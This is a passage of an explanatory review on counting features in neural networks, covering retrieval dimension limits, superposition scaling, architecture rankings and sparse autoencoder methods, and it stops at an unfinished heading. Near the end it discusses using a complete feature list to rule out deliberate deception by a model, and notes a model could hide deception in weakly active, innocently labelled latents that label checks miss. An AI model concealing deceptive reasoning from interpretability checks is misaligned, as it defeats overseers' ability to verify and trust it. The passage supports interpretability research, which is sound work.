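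documents = −10.5 + 4.03d + 0.052d² + 0.0037d³

where d is the number of dimensions. Extending the curve gave limits of 500,000 documents at 512 dimensions, 4 million at 1,024 and 250 million at 4,096, which is about the largest size used in research. Weller and colleagues concluded that even the largest vectors cannot represent every combination of documents in a search of the whole web.

The cubic term accounts for more than 99 per cent of the limit at 4,096 dimensions. At 18 dimensions, it accounts for only 22 of the 100 documents, while the linear term accounts for 73. A close fit at small sizes therefore can't show that the cubic term still describes the limit at sizes where it dominates.

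Mathematical results suggest a different form. A 1985 theorem implies that five dimensions are enough to retrieve every pair from any number of documents. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) explain that the difficulty is the margin, which is how far relevant documents score above a threshold and the others score below it. For 100 documents in five dimensions, their formula guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is so small that rounding in 32-bit arithmetic would erase it.

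They also prove that the best possible margin requires on the order of r log(n/r) dimensions, where n is the number of documents and r is the number relevant to each query. The width needed to hold n features with r active has the same form, and the proofs draw on the same theory of compressed sensing. If r stays fixed, the number of documents can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, much faster than the cubic curve.

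The choice of training loss also affects the measured limit. Weller and colleagues mainly used the InfoNCE loss, which compares the scores of all the documents for each query. Bangachev and colleagues compared it with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question. After 100,000 steps, the sigmoid loss had separated relevant from irrelevant documents in far fewer dimensions. The cubic curve therefore shows where one training method plateaus, and vectors of the same size can do more than it shows.

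Weller and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of dimensions that holds at any size. The bound depends heavily on the number of relevant documents per query. With a margin of 0.1, retrieving any pair out of 100 billion documents takes at least 21 dimensions, while retrieving any 1,000 out of a million takes at least 3,296. So dimension could be an obstacle for queries with many relevant documents, even if the extrapolated limit for pairs is wrong.

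### The LIMIT benchmark

Weller and colleagues built a benchmark called LIMIT to test real search models. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things a person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?". Each query has two correct answers, both from the same set of 46 documents, and the queries together cover nearly every possible pair from that set.

Although their vectors had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, the models struggled to place even 20 per cent of the correct documents among their top 100 results. In a version with only the 46 relevant documents, the best model's top two results still included fewer than 60 per cent of the correct documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read the same 46 documents and all the queries at once, answered every query correctly.

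These failures can't be due to the extrapolated limit. Directly adjusted vectors could handle the 46 documents in 12 dimensions, and the cubic curve puts the limit at 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the failures on the small version suggest other weaknesses. They found that scores rose with the number of dimensions, but extra dimensions could also help a model that uses its space inefficiently.

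Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, separated the two explanations. They kept each document's vector fixed and searched for the query vector that best ranked the correct documents above the rest. Using these query vectors, they retrieved at least 95 per cent of the correct documents on nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, even with 768-dimensional document vectors from a small model. The main exception was a dataset in which the typical query had more than 500 correct documents.

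Models that had to produce the query vector from the query's text rarely found more than 50 per cent of the correct documents. On LIMIT, one model learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8 per cent of the correct documents for new queries. Wikum and colleagues chose their query vectors knowing the answers, so their results show what the document vectors allow, not what a model could achieve on a new query. That is still enough to show that a lack of capacity was not the main problem on these datasets.

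Dimension may matter more in other applications. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a study of product search, attributes 40.2 per cent of 500 failed searches to too few dimensions. The researchers sorted the failures by hand, so the figure depends on their judgment. When they shortened the vectors of a trained model, easy queries needed 32 dimensions and hard ones needed 256. A model can need that many dimensions even if better training could fit the same information into fewer. A curve fitted to trained search models, as in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026), is more relevant to choosing a vector size than one fitted to vectors that don't represent text.

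### Superposition and the loss of larger models

A form is more likely to transfer if there is a reason for it and it doesn't depend on unknown properties of the data. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore derived such a form from the 2022 toy model and tested it on real language models. In the toy model, they made some features more common than others and controlled the amount of superposition with a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the feature vectors.

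With little superposition, the network represented the most common features and left out the rest. Its loss was roughly proportional to the total frequency of the features it left out. If a feature's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α, with α above 1, this loss falls as 1/width^(α−1) in the ideal case. The exponent depends on α, so applying this result to a language model would require knowing how common the model's features are.

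With strong superposition, the network represented all the features, and the loss came mainly from interference. The squared overlap between two directions is typically about 1/width, so the loss also fell as 1/width. This held for a wide range of distributions of feature frequency, though not for very steep ones. Increasing the average number of active features raised the loss roughly in proportion at every width, which changes the constant but not the exponent. This is useful because nobody knows how many features are active in a real model.

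Liu, Liu and Gore tested the prediction on the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with models from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used the model's output layer, which has one vector per token, for the directions. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/width. They then fitted the formula

loss = C/width^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, which they allowed to vary with the model family and test data. The fitted exponent, a, was 0.91 ± 0.04. From a published scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

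Both exponents are slightly below the predicted value of 1. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes 47 per cent of the size-dependent loss instead of the predicted 50. The toy model therefore predicted the form quite well over a 700-fold range of model sizes.

The match is weaker evidence that interference causes the loss, because the wider models also have more layers. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that the part of the loss that depends on the number of layers falls at a similar rate, but they don't know its form. An earlier toy model, which they cite, also predicts that loss falls as 1/width, but for a different reason. In that model, many parts of the network do the same job with independent errors, and a wider network averages out more of the errors.

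Treating tokens as features also limits the result. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the measurements support an interpretation of the output layer but do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. It suggests testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or feature statistics change.

The form may also stop holding for the largest models. Liu, Liu and Gore expect limits on processing to matter more than limits on width in these models, because developers who went from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters mostly added layers. Even where the form holds, it predicts how the loss changes with width, not how many features a layer contains.

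### Do rankings of network designs recur?

Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025) ranked model designs using small synthetic tests, including the biography test of storage and several tests of reasoning. The comparison covered transformers and three "linear" designs with a fixed-size state: gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2. The networks had up to about 100 million parameters. The main finding was that adding Canon layers improves models. These layers add to each token's activations a weighted mix of its own activations and those of the three tokens before it.

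A follow-up, *Part 4.2*, tests some of the rankings in ordinary pretraining. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. The table compares the results with those of an earlier, smaller round of web pretraining.

| Ranking in small synthetic tests | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
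|---|---|---|
| Transformers improve with Canon layers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, gated linear attention matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Differences within noise | Same ranking on standard benchmarks |
| Transformers retrieve information from the text better than linear models | Gap visible but less convincing | Clear gap |
| Transformers learn lookups with several steps faster | All models fail at two steps | Nearly all models close to guessing |
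| With Canon layers, linear models store about 40% more bits per parameter | Not measured | Not measured |

The first row has the strongest evidence. At every size, the worst transformer with Canon layers had a higher average score on 13 benchmarks than the best transformer without them. At 8 billion parameters, the best average was 67.7 with Canon layers and 66.9 without. The difference is small, but the transformer with Canon layers also needed about 30 per cent fewer tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving.

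The middle column shows that a failed replication can be misleading. In the smaller runs, changing only the random starting point could shift scores by 2 to 4 percentage points, more than the gain from Canon layers. The gain became visible with at least ten times as many tokens and better text, although Allen-Zhu can't say which of the two made the difference. In the fourth row, even the largest runs can't test the ranking, because designs that perform at chance get about the same score.

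Allen-Zhu's larger study has limitations. It tests designs that Allen-Zhu developed, and it tries each one at two or three learning rates instead of repeating runs with different random seeds. It also uses improved versions of gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, and a modified Mamba2. Its largest models are about 120 times smaller than Inkling. Still, the rankings it could test mostly recurred in models about 80 times larger than the synthetic ones, which is better evidence of transfer than there is for any bits-per-parameter figure.

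The storage ranking in the last row has no direct test. With Canon layers at 8 billion parameters, gated linear attention (68.0) and Gated DeltaNet (68.2) had slightly higher benchmark averages than the transformer (67.7), but Mamba2 had a lower one (67.2). These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, so the scores are compatible with a storage advantage for two of the three designs. They can't confirm an advantage of 40 per cent, because benchmark points don't convert into bits.

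The storage ranking also depends on the training budget. Allen-Zhu measured storage after 100 exposures to each fact because the differences between designs shrink after 1,000. Allen-Zhu describes the synthetic results as differences in how fast designs learn rather than in what they can ultimately do. The 40 per cent advantage may therefore apply to facts that appear about 100 times in training and be much smaller for facts that appear more often.

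## What have counts of features in real models measured?

Most published counts of features in language models are counts of latents, the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Whoever trains the SAE chooses the dictionary's size, so the count partly reflects that choice.

### How an SAE produces a count

An SAE takes a layer's activations, x, and computes

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

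The first line gives one number for each latent, and a latent is active if its number is above zero. The second line rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its number. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ means fewer active latents but a larger error. TopK SAEs, a common variant, have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest numbers in f.

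The length of f is the dictionary size, which the experimenter fixes before training. Some latents stop activating on any input, and researchers call these dead. The feature count people quote is usually the dictionary size, sometimes minus the dead latents.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion sets of activations, and reset dead latents during training to use more of the dictionary. Their detailed analysis covers a dictionary of 4,096 latents. They looked for a simple measure of whether an SAE was working, comparable to a language model's loss on unseen text, but found none satisfactory.

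They also deliberately chose a fairly weak method, because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself can't access, whereas an SAE reads activations in much the same way as the model's own MLP layers do. A higher count from a stronger algorithm would therefore not necessarily be a better estimate of how many features the model uses.

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI applied SAEs to much larger models. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results as millions of interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and something similar in GPT-4. Anthropic's largest dictionary, for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million latents, but roughly 65 per cent were dead, which leaves about 12 million. Anthropic's SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. OpenAI's largest GPT-4 dictionary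 had 16 million latents, of which about 7 per cent were dead. We can't conclude from these counts that GPT-4 has more features than Claude 3 Sonnet, because the companies chose different dictionary sizes and used different methods to prevent dead latents.

Later work often uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In 2025, Anthropic trained a version with 30 million latents across all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers there used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how latents influence one another and the model's output on a particular prompt. They again chose the number of latents.

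### Larger dictionaries split and combine features

If a model had a fixed list of features, we might expect an SAE to stop improving once its dictionary was large enough. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small with the same sparsity penalty. The table shows six of them.

| Dictionary size | Active latents per token | Reconstruction error |
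|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The first doubling of dictionary size cut the error by 18 per cent and the last by 6 per cent. The error was still falling at the largest size, so these results don't identify a size at which the dictionary is complete.

Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary are narrower versions of latents in a smaller one, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters.

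To distinguish splitting from real discoveries, they inserted latents from the 1,536-entry dictionary into the 768-entry one, one at a time. A drop in error meant that the latent added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise meant that it mostly duplicated information already there. Whether the error rose or fell depended largely on how closely the latent's direction matched an existing one, so they used a similarity of 0.7 as the dividing line (1 means identical directions). By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents were new and 879 resembled at least one latent in the smaller dictionary.

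One of the new latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 when this latent was inactive to 3.29 when it was active. The larger SAE's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was missing information about this phrase, so its count of features was too low even when judged by its own error.

Large dictionaries can also count combinations of independent features, such as a latent for "blue square", because these lower the sparsity penalty.

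Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 latents in one of their dictionaries. The second SAE had only 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each original latent. For example, it broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

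The second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so we can't replace 49,152 with 2,304 as the true count. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They did not test the very large dictionaries, but training also rewards combining features in those.

### General features can disappear into specific ones

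In feature absorption, one latent takes over the role of another, as when a latent for "Canada" takes over the role of one for "country". This affects what the latents mean more than how many there are. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated it using a toy dataset of four features in perpendicular directions and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four exactly.

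They then allowed feature 1 to appear only together with feature 0, just as the word "short" always starts with S. One latent now responded to feature 0 only when feature 1 was absent. Another responded to feature 1 and pointed in the combined direction of both features. The SAE still had four working latents and the data still had four features, but the latents no longer matched the features one to one.

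They also proved that this arrangement lowers the loss. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both features are present, p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. In their setup, reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the two latents contribute

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

to the sparsity penalty, before multiplying by λ. In the toy data, p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20, so full absorption cuts this from 0.30 to 0.25. An SAE can thus lower its loss by misrepresenting the features, with no increase in error to warn the experimenter.

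The same thing happened in an SAE with about 16,000 latents for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent appeared to represent "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short". A latent for "short" activated instead, and its direction contained a small "starts with S" component. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the word's first letter. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" feature even though the latent for it was inactive.

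"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. It tested only first-letter features, so the rate for other kinds of feature could differ. The paper also suggests that its measure misses some cases, such as those where several latents share the absorbed feature.

### Different random seeds give different lists

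Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features from the same layer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, maximising the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if its latents had a similarity of at least 0.7 in both their encoder weights and their decoder weights. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, 30 per cent were shared.

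Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. By the same method, if each SAE drew latents at random from one fixed list, an overlap of 42 per cent between two SAEs would imply a list of about 78,000. Only about 1 per cent of one SAE's latents would then have no match in any of eight others. But when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the others.

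SAEs therefore don't sample evenly from a list of 78,000. The list could be far longer, with some features that nearly every SAE finds and many that few find. The latents that Paulo and Belrose found in all nine SAEs did tend to be active most often, although some frequently active latents had no match. Alternatively, there may be no fixed list, and each SAE may divide the same activations differently. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

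At least one of the unmatched latents was interpretable. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict when it would be active. On average, though, latents shared by more SAEs were easier to explain.

The 30 and 42 per cent figures depend on the method. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller dictionaries and a sparsity penalty had found over 90 per cent of latents in common. The figures still show that a researcher can't assume one training run has found the features of a layer.

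### The part of the activations that latents do not explain

The share of activations an SAE leaves unexplained may not show how many more latents a complete count of features would need. Estimating that number from the error assumes that the error consists of features the SAE hasn't learned yet. In OpenAI's 2024 work, however, the curve that best fitted the error as dictionaries grew included a constant that more latents would not remove.

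In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this error in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear formula to predict the error from the original activations, then tested it on activations not used for fitting. Depending on the SAE, the formula explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the error. They call the part it explains linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

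In middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, increasing the dictionary size of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by several orders of magnitude reduced the linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant when the number of active latents was held fixed. Larger SAEs also made large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error to see whether the nonlinear part contained undiscovered features. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part had a higher reconstruction error and less interpretable latents, which suggests that this part contains fewer features of the kind an SAE can learn. The nonlinear part still affects the model's output, because both parts worsened next-token predictions in proportion to their size.

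The nonlinear error has been roughly constant across existing dictionaries, but it is a guess that it would stay constant in much larger ones. Better methods can also shrink it, and using the SAE outputs from an earlier part of the model reduced it noticeably. But as long as some of the error comes from something other than missing latents, we can't infer how many features remain from the unexplained share.

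### Interpretable latents in untrained models

Researchers often defend a count by showing that most latents have a clear meaning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this defence in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The copies had learned nothing from text, except in one version that kept the trained embeddings.

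For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and asked a version of Llama 3.1 70B to describe what each responds to. The same model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens were the ones on which the latent was active. The scores for the trained and random models overlapped at 6.9 billion parameters. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, and the scores dropped nearly to chance.

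The control suggests that the apparent meaning can come from the input text. A random network still gives the word "cat" the same embedding each time, and Heap and colleagues suggest that such a network may largely preserve the sparse structure in the text. An SAE can then find an easily described latent for "cat" even though the network has learned nothing about cats.

Heap and colleagues did separate trained models from random ones with a different measure, which was how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if the latents represented more abstract properties. In random models, latents mostly remained tied to one or a few tokens.

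Bricken and colleagues, however, had found that interpretability scores clearly distinguished their trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues found a similar gap between trained and random models at their smallest sizes, but it narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite a study in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. They argue that chess is different because its useful concepts are not necessarily rare, whereas in language a concept often coincides with a rare word.

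Heap and colleagues accept that some latents in trained models reflect learned computation. Their result shows only that a high average score does not establish this. Interventions give better evidence. For example, Chanin and colleagues changed one component of the "short" latent and checked the effect on the model's answer. But researchers can't easily do this for millions of latents, so the evidence for most latents in a large count is weaker.

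### Counting by entropy

Bereska and colleagues tried to make the count depend less on dictionary size by weighting latents by how much the network uses them. They add up each latent's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share, pᵢ. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where the sum in the exponent, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one of them has 97 per cent of the activity and the others have 1 per cent each, F is only 1.2. Adding a million latents that are almost never active would hardly change it.

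Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and they measure superposition as F divided by the actual number of neurons. This interpretation is questionable for rare features, because two independent features need two perpendicular directions to avoid interference, even if one is so rare that F is barely above 1.

They tested the measure on 100 toy models of the 2022 type, each compressing 20 features into 5 neurons, at different levels of sparsity. They first measured superposition from the toy models' weights, then estimated the same values using only SAEs with 40 latents. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that the measure rises and falls with superposition in these models, but it doesn't show that the absolute numbers are right.

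The count still depends on the SAE. In a small network trained on parity puzzles, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was at least 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing across the range tested, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to feature splitting. With a penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed the features. They could recognise a sensible penalty because the puzzles limit how many features are meaningful, but nobody has such a limit for a language model.

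In Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active in one early MLP layer, and the paper's text gives an effective feature count (F) of 5,600. A figure caption gives a peak of 10,000, or about 20 per neuron, for what appears to be the same layer. The two values differ by almost a factor of two, but either implies many more effective features than neurons. MLP layers had the highest counts and attention layers the lowest.

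By contrast, Bereska and colleagues also tested small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences. When they reduced the models' dimensions, F never exceeded the number of neurons, and performance eventually collapsed. They think this is because the features in these tasks are not sparse, which fits the toy-model prediction that superposition needs sparsity.

Bereska and colleagues also used F to compare image classifiers before and after adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist inputs altered to fool it. The number of effective features as much as doubled on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60 per cent on ten-class tasks. These comparisons are more reliable than absolute counts because both classifiers are measured with the same SAE settings. The researchers recommend using F this way and leave testing on language models with billions of parameters to future work.

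## Does the number of features decide whether a frontier model can be completely interpreted?

A complete list of a model's features would let researchers make claims about everything the model does, not only the parts they had examined. Estimates of the list's length for one model differ by a factor of more than 2,000. The length affects how much work interpretation would take, but it doesn't determine whether complete interpretation is possible.

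### Why researchers want a complete list

Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Testing the model on examples can't give that confidence, because the model may behave differently on inputs nobody tried. They argued that a list of every feature would be a large step towards that confidence, since researchers could then make claims about all features at once. The list might also reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for.

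They hoped to show, for example, that none of a model's deception features takes part in certain circuits. A circuit is a group of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out a computation. A model might use its deception features to follow the plot of a crime novel, for instance, but not to report the results of its own work. They didn't expect to find a model with no deception features, because any model that represents the world well will represent deception too.

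To establish such a claim, researchers would need every deception feature, a full account of the circuits, and evidence that the two stay separate on all inputs. Elhage and colleagues warned that a set of directions that works only on a narrow range of text is not enough, because a safety claim must also hold for inputs unlike the training data.

Superposition makes it hard to list all of a model's features. If every feature had its own neuron, a list of neurons would be a list of features. With superposition, researchers first have to find the direction that represents each feature. If they had all the directions, they could use compressed sensing to convert a layer's activations into those of a larger imaginary network with one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore call any method that lists all the features a "solution to superposition".

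### Five estimates for one model

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) presented the dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Robert Aizi (2024) was surprised by how large the dictionary was compared with the width of the layer. His LessWrong post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, started a discussion of how many features to expect.

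Most of the estimates came from the commenter LawrenceC and another commenter who replied to him. LawrenceC says in *All of LawrenceC's Comments + Replies* that he worked on ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks thoroughly, between two periods at METR, which evaluates AI models. Claude 3 Sonnet's size is not public, so he guessed that it was close to Llama 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and a width of about 8,192.

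The first three rows of the table are from the discussion. The last two replace its guess about memorised information with the toy-model rates of Allen-Zhu and Li and *How much can language models memorize?*

| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | Features | Parameters per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters divided by width | 70 billion / 8,192 | 8.5 million | 8,192 |
| Width squared | 8,192² | 67 million | about 1,000 |
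| Guess at memorised bits, 12 bits per feature | 6 billion / 12 | 500 million | 140 |
| 2 bits per parameter, 12 bits per feature | 140 billion / 12 | 12 billion | 6 |
| 3.6 bits per parameter, 12 bits per feature | 252 billion / 12 | 21 billion | 3.3 |

The counts differ because each row divides the same 70 billion parameters by a different assumed number of parameters per feature, based on the last column. In the top row, each feature uses as many parameters as the layer has dimensions. In the bottom row, each feature uses 12 bits, which is about 3.3 parameters if each parameter stores 3.6 bits. That is about 2,500 times fewer parameters per feature, so the bottom row's count is about 2,500 times larger.

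No experiment measured the cost per feature in any row, so the disagreement between the estimates is about an assumption and not about evidence.

### What each estimate assumes

The figure of 8.5 million comes from a parameter count, not from a toy model. LawrenceC reasoned that recovering a model's features might take about as many parameters as the model has. A dictionary stores each direction as 8,192 numbers, so 8.5 million directions take about 70 billion numbers. The estimate is therefore the size of a dictionary with as many parameters as the model, and a larger dictionary might find more features.

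For the width-squared estimate, he cited theory and memorisation experiments in which the number of things a model can know grows with the square of its width. This growth rate does not determine the constant that multiplies the squared width. For example, the sharp threshold for linear associative memories implies that one square matrix of width 8,192 can recall about 2.3 million pairs, whereas the square of the width is about 67 million. But a model with 70 billion parameters has as many weights as about 1,000 such matrices, and if every one stored pairs at the threshold, the model would hold about 2.4 billion pairs. The same kind of theory can therefore support a count far below or far above 67 million.

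The reply that led to the figure of 500 million started from a guess that a 70-billion-parameter model stores about 6 billion bits of memorised information. That is 0.086 bits per parameter, about 1/23 of Allen-Zhu and Li's rate and 1/42 of the rate for random strings. LawrenceC thought the guess was quite reasonable, or maybe a bit high.

The low guess could be right. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when facts were mixed with junk text, models stored 0.05 bits per parameter after 100 exposures. At that rate, the model would store 3.5 billion bits, enough for about 290 million features. Their experiments can therefore give estimates anywhere from 290 million to 12 billion features, depending on which training conditions one thinks are closest to real pretraining.

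The figure of 12 bits per feature is also a guess, and the commenter who made it called it "probably a bit optimistic". At 6 bits per feature, the last three counts in the table would double.

Converting bits into features also assumes that each piece of stored information has its own feature, which needn't be true. The attributes of 1 million people in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contain 47.6 million bits, which the conversion turns into about 4 million features. But a network could represent the same facts with about 1 million features, one for each person and about 1,100 more for the cities, universities, majors, employers, genders and parts of birth dates. The facts would then be stored in the connections between features, so a complete list of the features wouldn't show where each person was born.

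### One layer or the whole model

Templeton and colleagues' 34 million latents describe a single layer, and LawrenceC used his two estimates to judge whether that number was reasonable. The three estimates based on bits cover everything the model has memorised in all its layers. Comparing 500 million with 34 million therefore doesn't show that the SAE found 7 per cent of the features.

Converting a per-layer feature count to a whole-model count requires knowing how many layers each feature lasts. If every feature lasted through all the layers, the two counts would be equal. If each layer had entirely new features, the whole-model count would be the per-layer count multiplied by the number of layers. Real models are presumably somewhere in between, and none of the five estimates addresses how long features last.

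The estimates also depend on the assumed width. Aizi considered widths from about 12,000, the width of GPT-3, to 30,000, which would fit a model with a trillion parameters. At 30,000, the width-squared estimate rises from 67 million to 900 million, and the estimate from dividing parameters by width rises from 8.5 million to 33 million.

The commenters didn't rely much on their own numbers. The one who proposed 500 million doubted that SAEs would work at that level of sparsity, so he considered the calculation mostly irrelevant. He was also "pretty skeptical" of the plan to "scale up SAEs and get all the features". LawrenceC agreed on both points. He also thought that models use a lot of the structure in the world to store more knowledge in fewer memorised bits, and that current SAEs can't find or reflect much of that structure. He concluded only that researchers probably need many more features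 than they used to look for.

### The cost of finding and describing features

The best argument for enumerating features is that a model's weights contain a limited amount of information, and whatever the model has learned must be in them. A long list would take a lot of work, but computers can do much of it. Anthropic's largest dictionaries grew about 260-fold between 2023 and 2024, and language models already write descriptions of latents.

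A rough calculation shows what the different counts would mean in practice. An ordinary SAE uses 8,192 numbers to detect each latent and another 8,192 to add it back. Suppose, for illustration, that an automated system processes 10,000 tokens to describe and test each latent, and a person then spends one minute checking the result.

| Features | Parameters in the SAE | Tokens for automated descriptions | Human checking |
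|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 million | 140 billion | 85 billion | about 70 person-years |
| 500 million | 8.2 trillion | 5 trillion | about 4,200 person-years |
| 21 billion | 344 trillion | 210 trillion | 175,000 person-years |

With 8.5 million features, the whole job looks like an ordinary large research project. With 500 million, the SAE would have about 117 times as many parameters as the model. Training it on 40 billion tokens, as OpenAI did with its 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4, would take very roughly as much computation as training the model on 4.7 trillion tokens, about a third of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. This would be expensive but not absurd for a company that trains frontier models, although training a separate SAE for every layer would multiply the cost.

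Listing even 21 billion features would be possible in principle. Training the SAE would take about as much compute as 13 such pretraining runs, and people would have to check a sample of the features rather than all of them. Better methods could change these figures a great deal, because an SAE doesn't have to use all its parameters on every token.

The Human Genome Project is an encouraging precedent for listing a frontier model's feature directions, since it produced a sequence of about 3 billion letters when that was a huge undertaking. But biologists are still working out what much of the sequence does, and interpretability researchers with a list of directions would be in a similar position.

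Elhage and colleagues also considered changing the model instead of decoding it. In their toy models, penalizing activations removed superposition entirely but raised the loss. The transition was abrupt, which gave them some hope that every model has a regime without superposition. They expected language models to perform much worse in that regime if the number of neurons stays fixed, because language contains so many rare features.

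*Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that mixture-of-experts models might need less superposition because they can have many more neurons without using them all on every token. It also suggests combining two approaches, by first reducing superposition and then decoding what is left. A small reduction should barely increase the loss, because a trained model uses roughly the amount of superposition that minimises its loss, and the loss changes very little close to a minimum. According to the paper, all of these approaches are possible for toy models but very difficult for modern language models.

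### Checking what a feature means

An automated description can be accurate for a latent's strongest activations and wrong for most of the others. Aizi's example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. At very high activations it does correspond to the bridge, and Anthropic made a version of the model that kept mentioning the bridge by holding the latent at ten times its normal maximum. But Aizi estimated by eye from Anthropic's chart that fewer than 10 per cent of the latent's activations were very high. Anthropic's automated scoring rated the typical text that activated the latent as irrelevant to the bridge.

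One commenter replied that strong activations deserve more weight because removing weak ones harms the model's predictions less. He agreed that weak ones still matter, since a model could represent deception through weak activations of several latents with innocent labels, and checking the labels would miss it. As some evidence against this worry, he noted that when Anthropic suppressed a latent for code errors and gave the model faulty code, the model predicted the output that correct code would have produced.

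An intervention like that takes more work than writing a label, because someone has to find suitable inputs, decide what the model should do if the description is right, and compare the results. The work per feature may therefore be far greater than in the table, and it depends more on the quality of the evidence required than on the number of features.

### Checking how features interact

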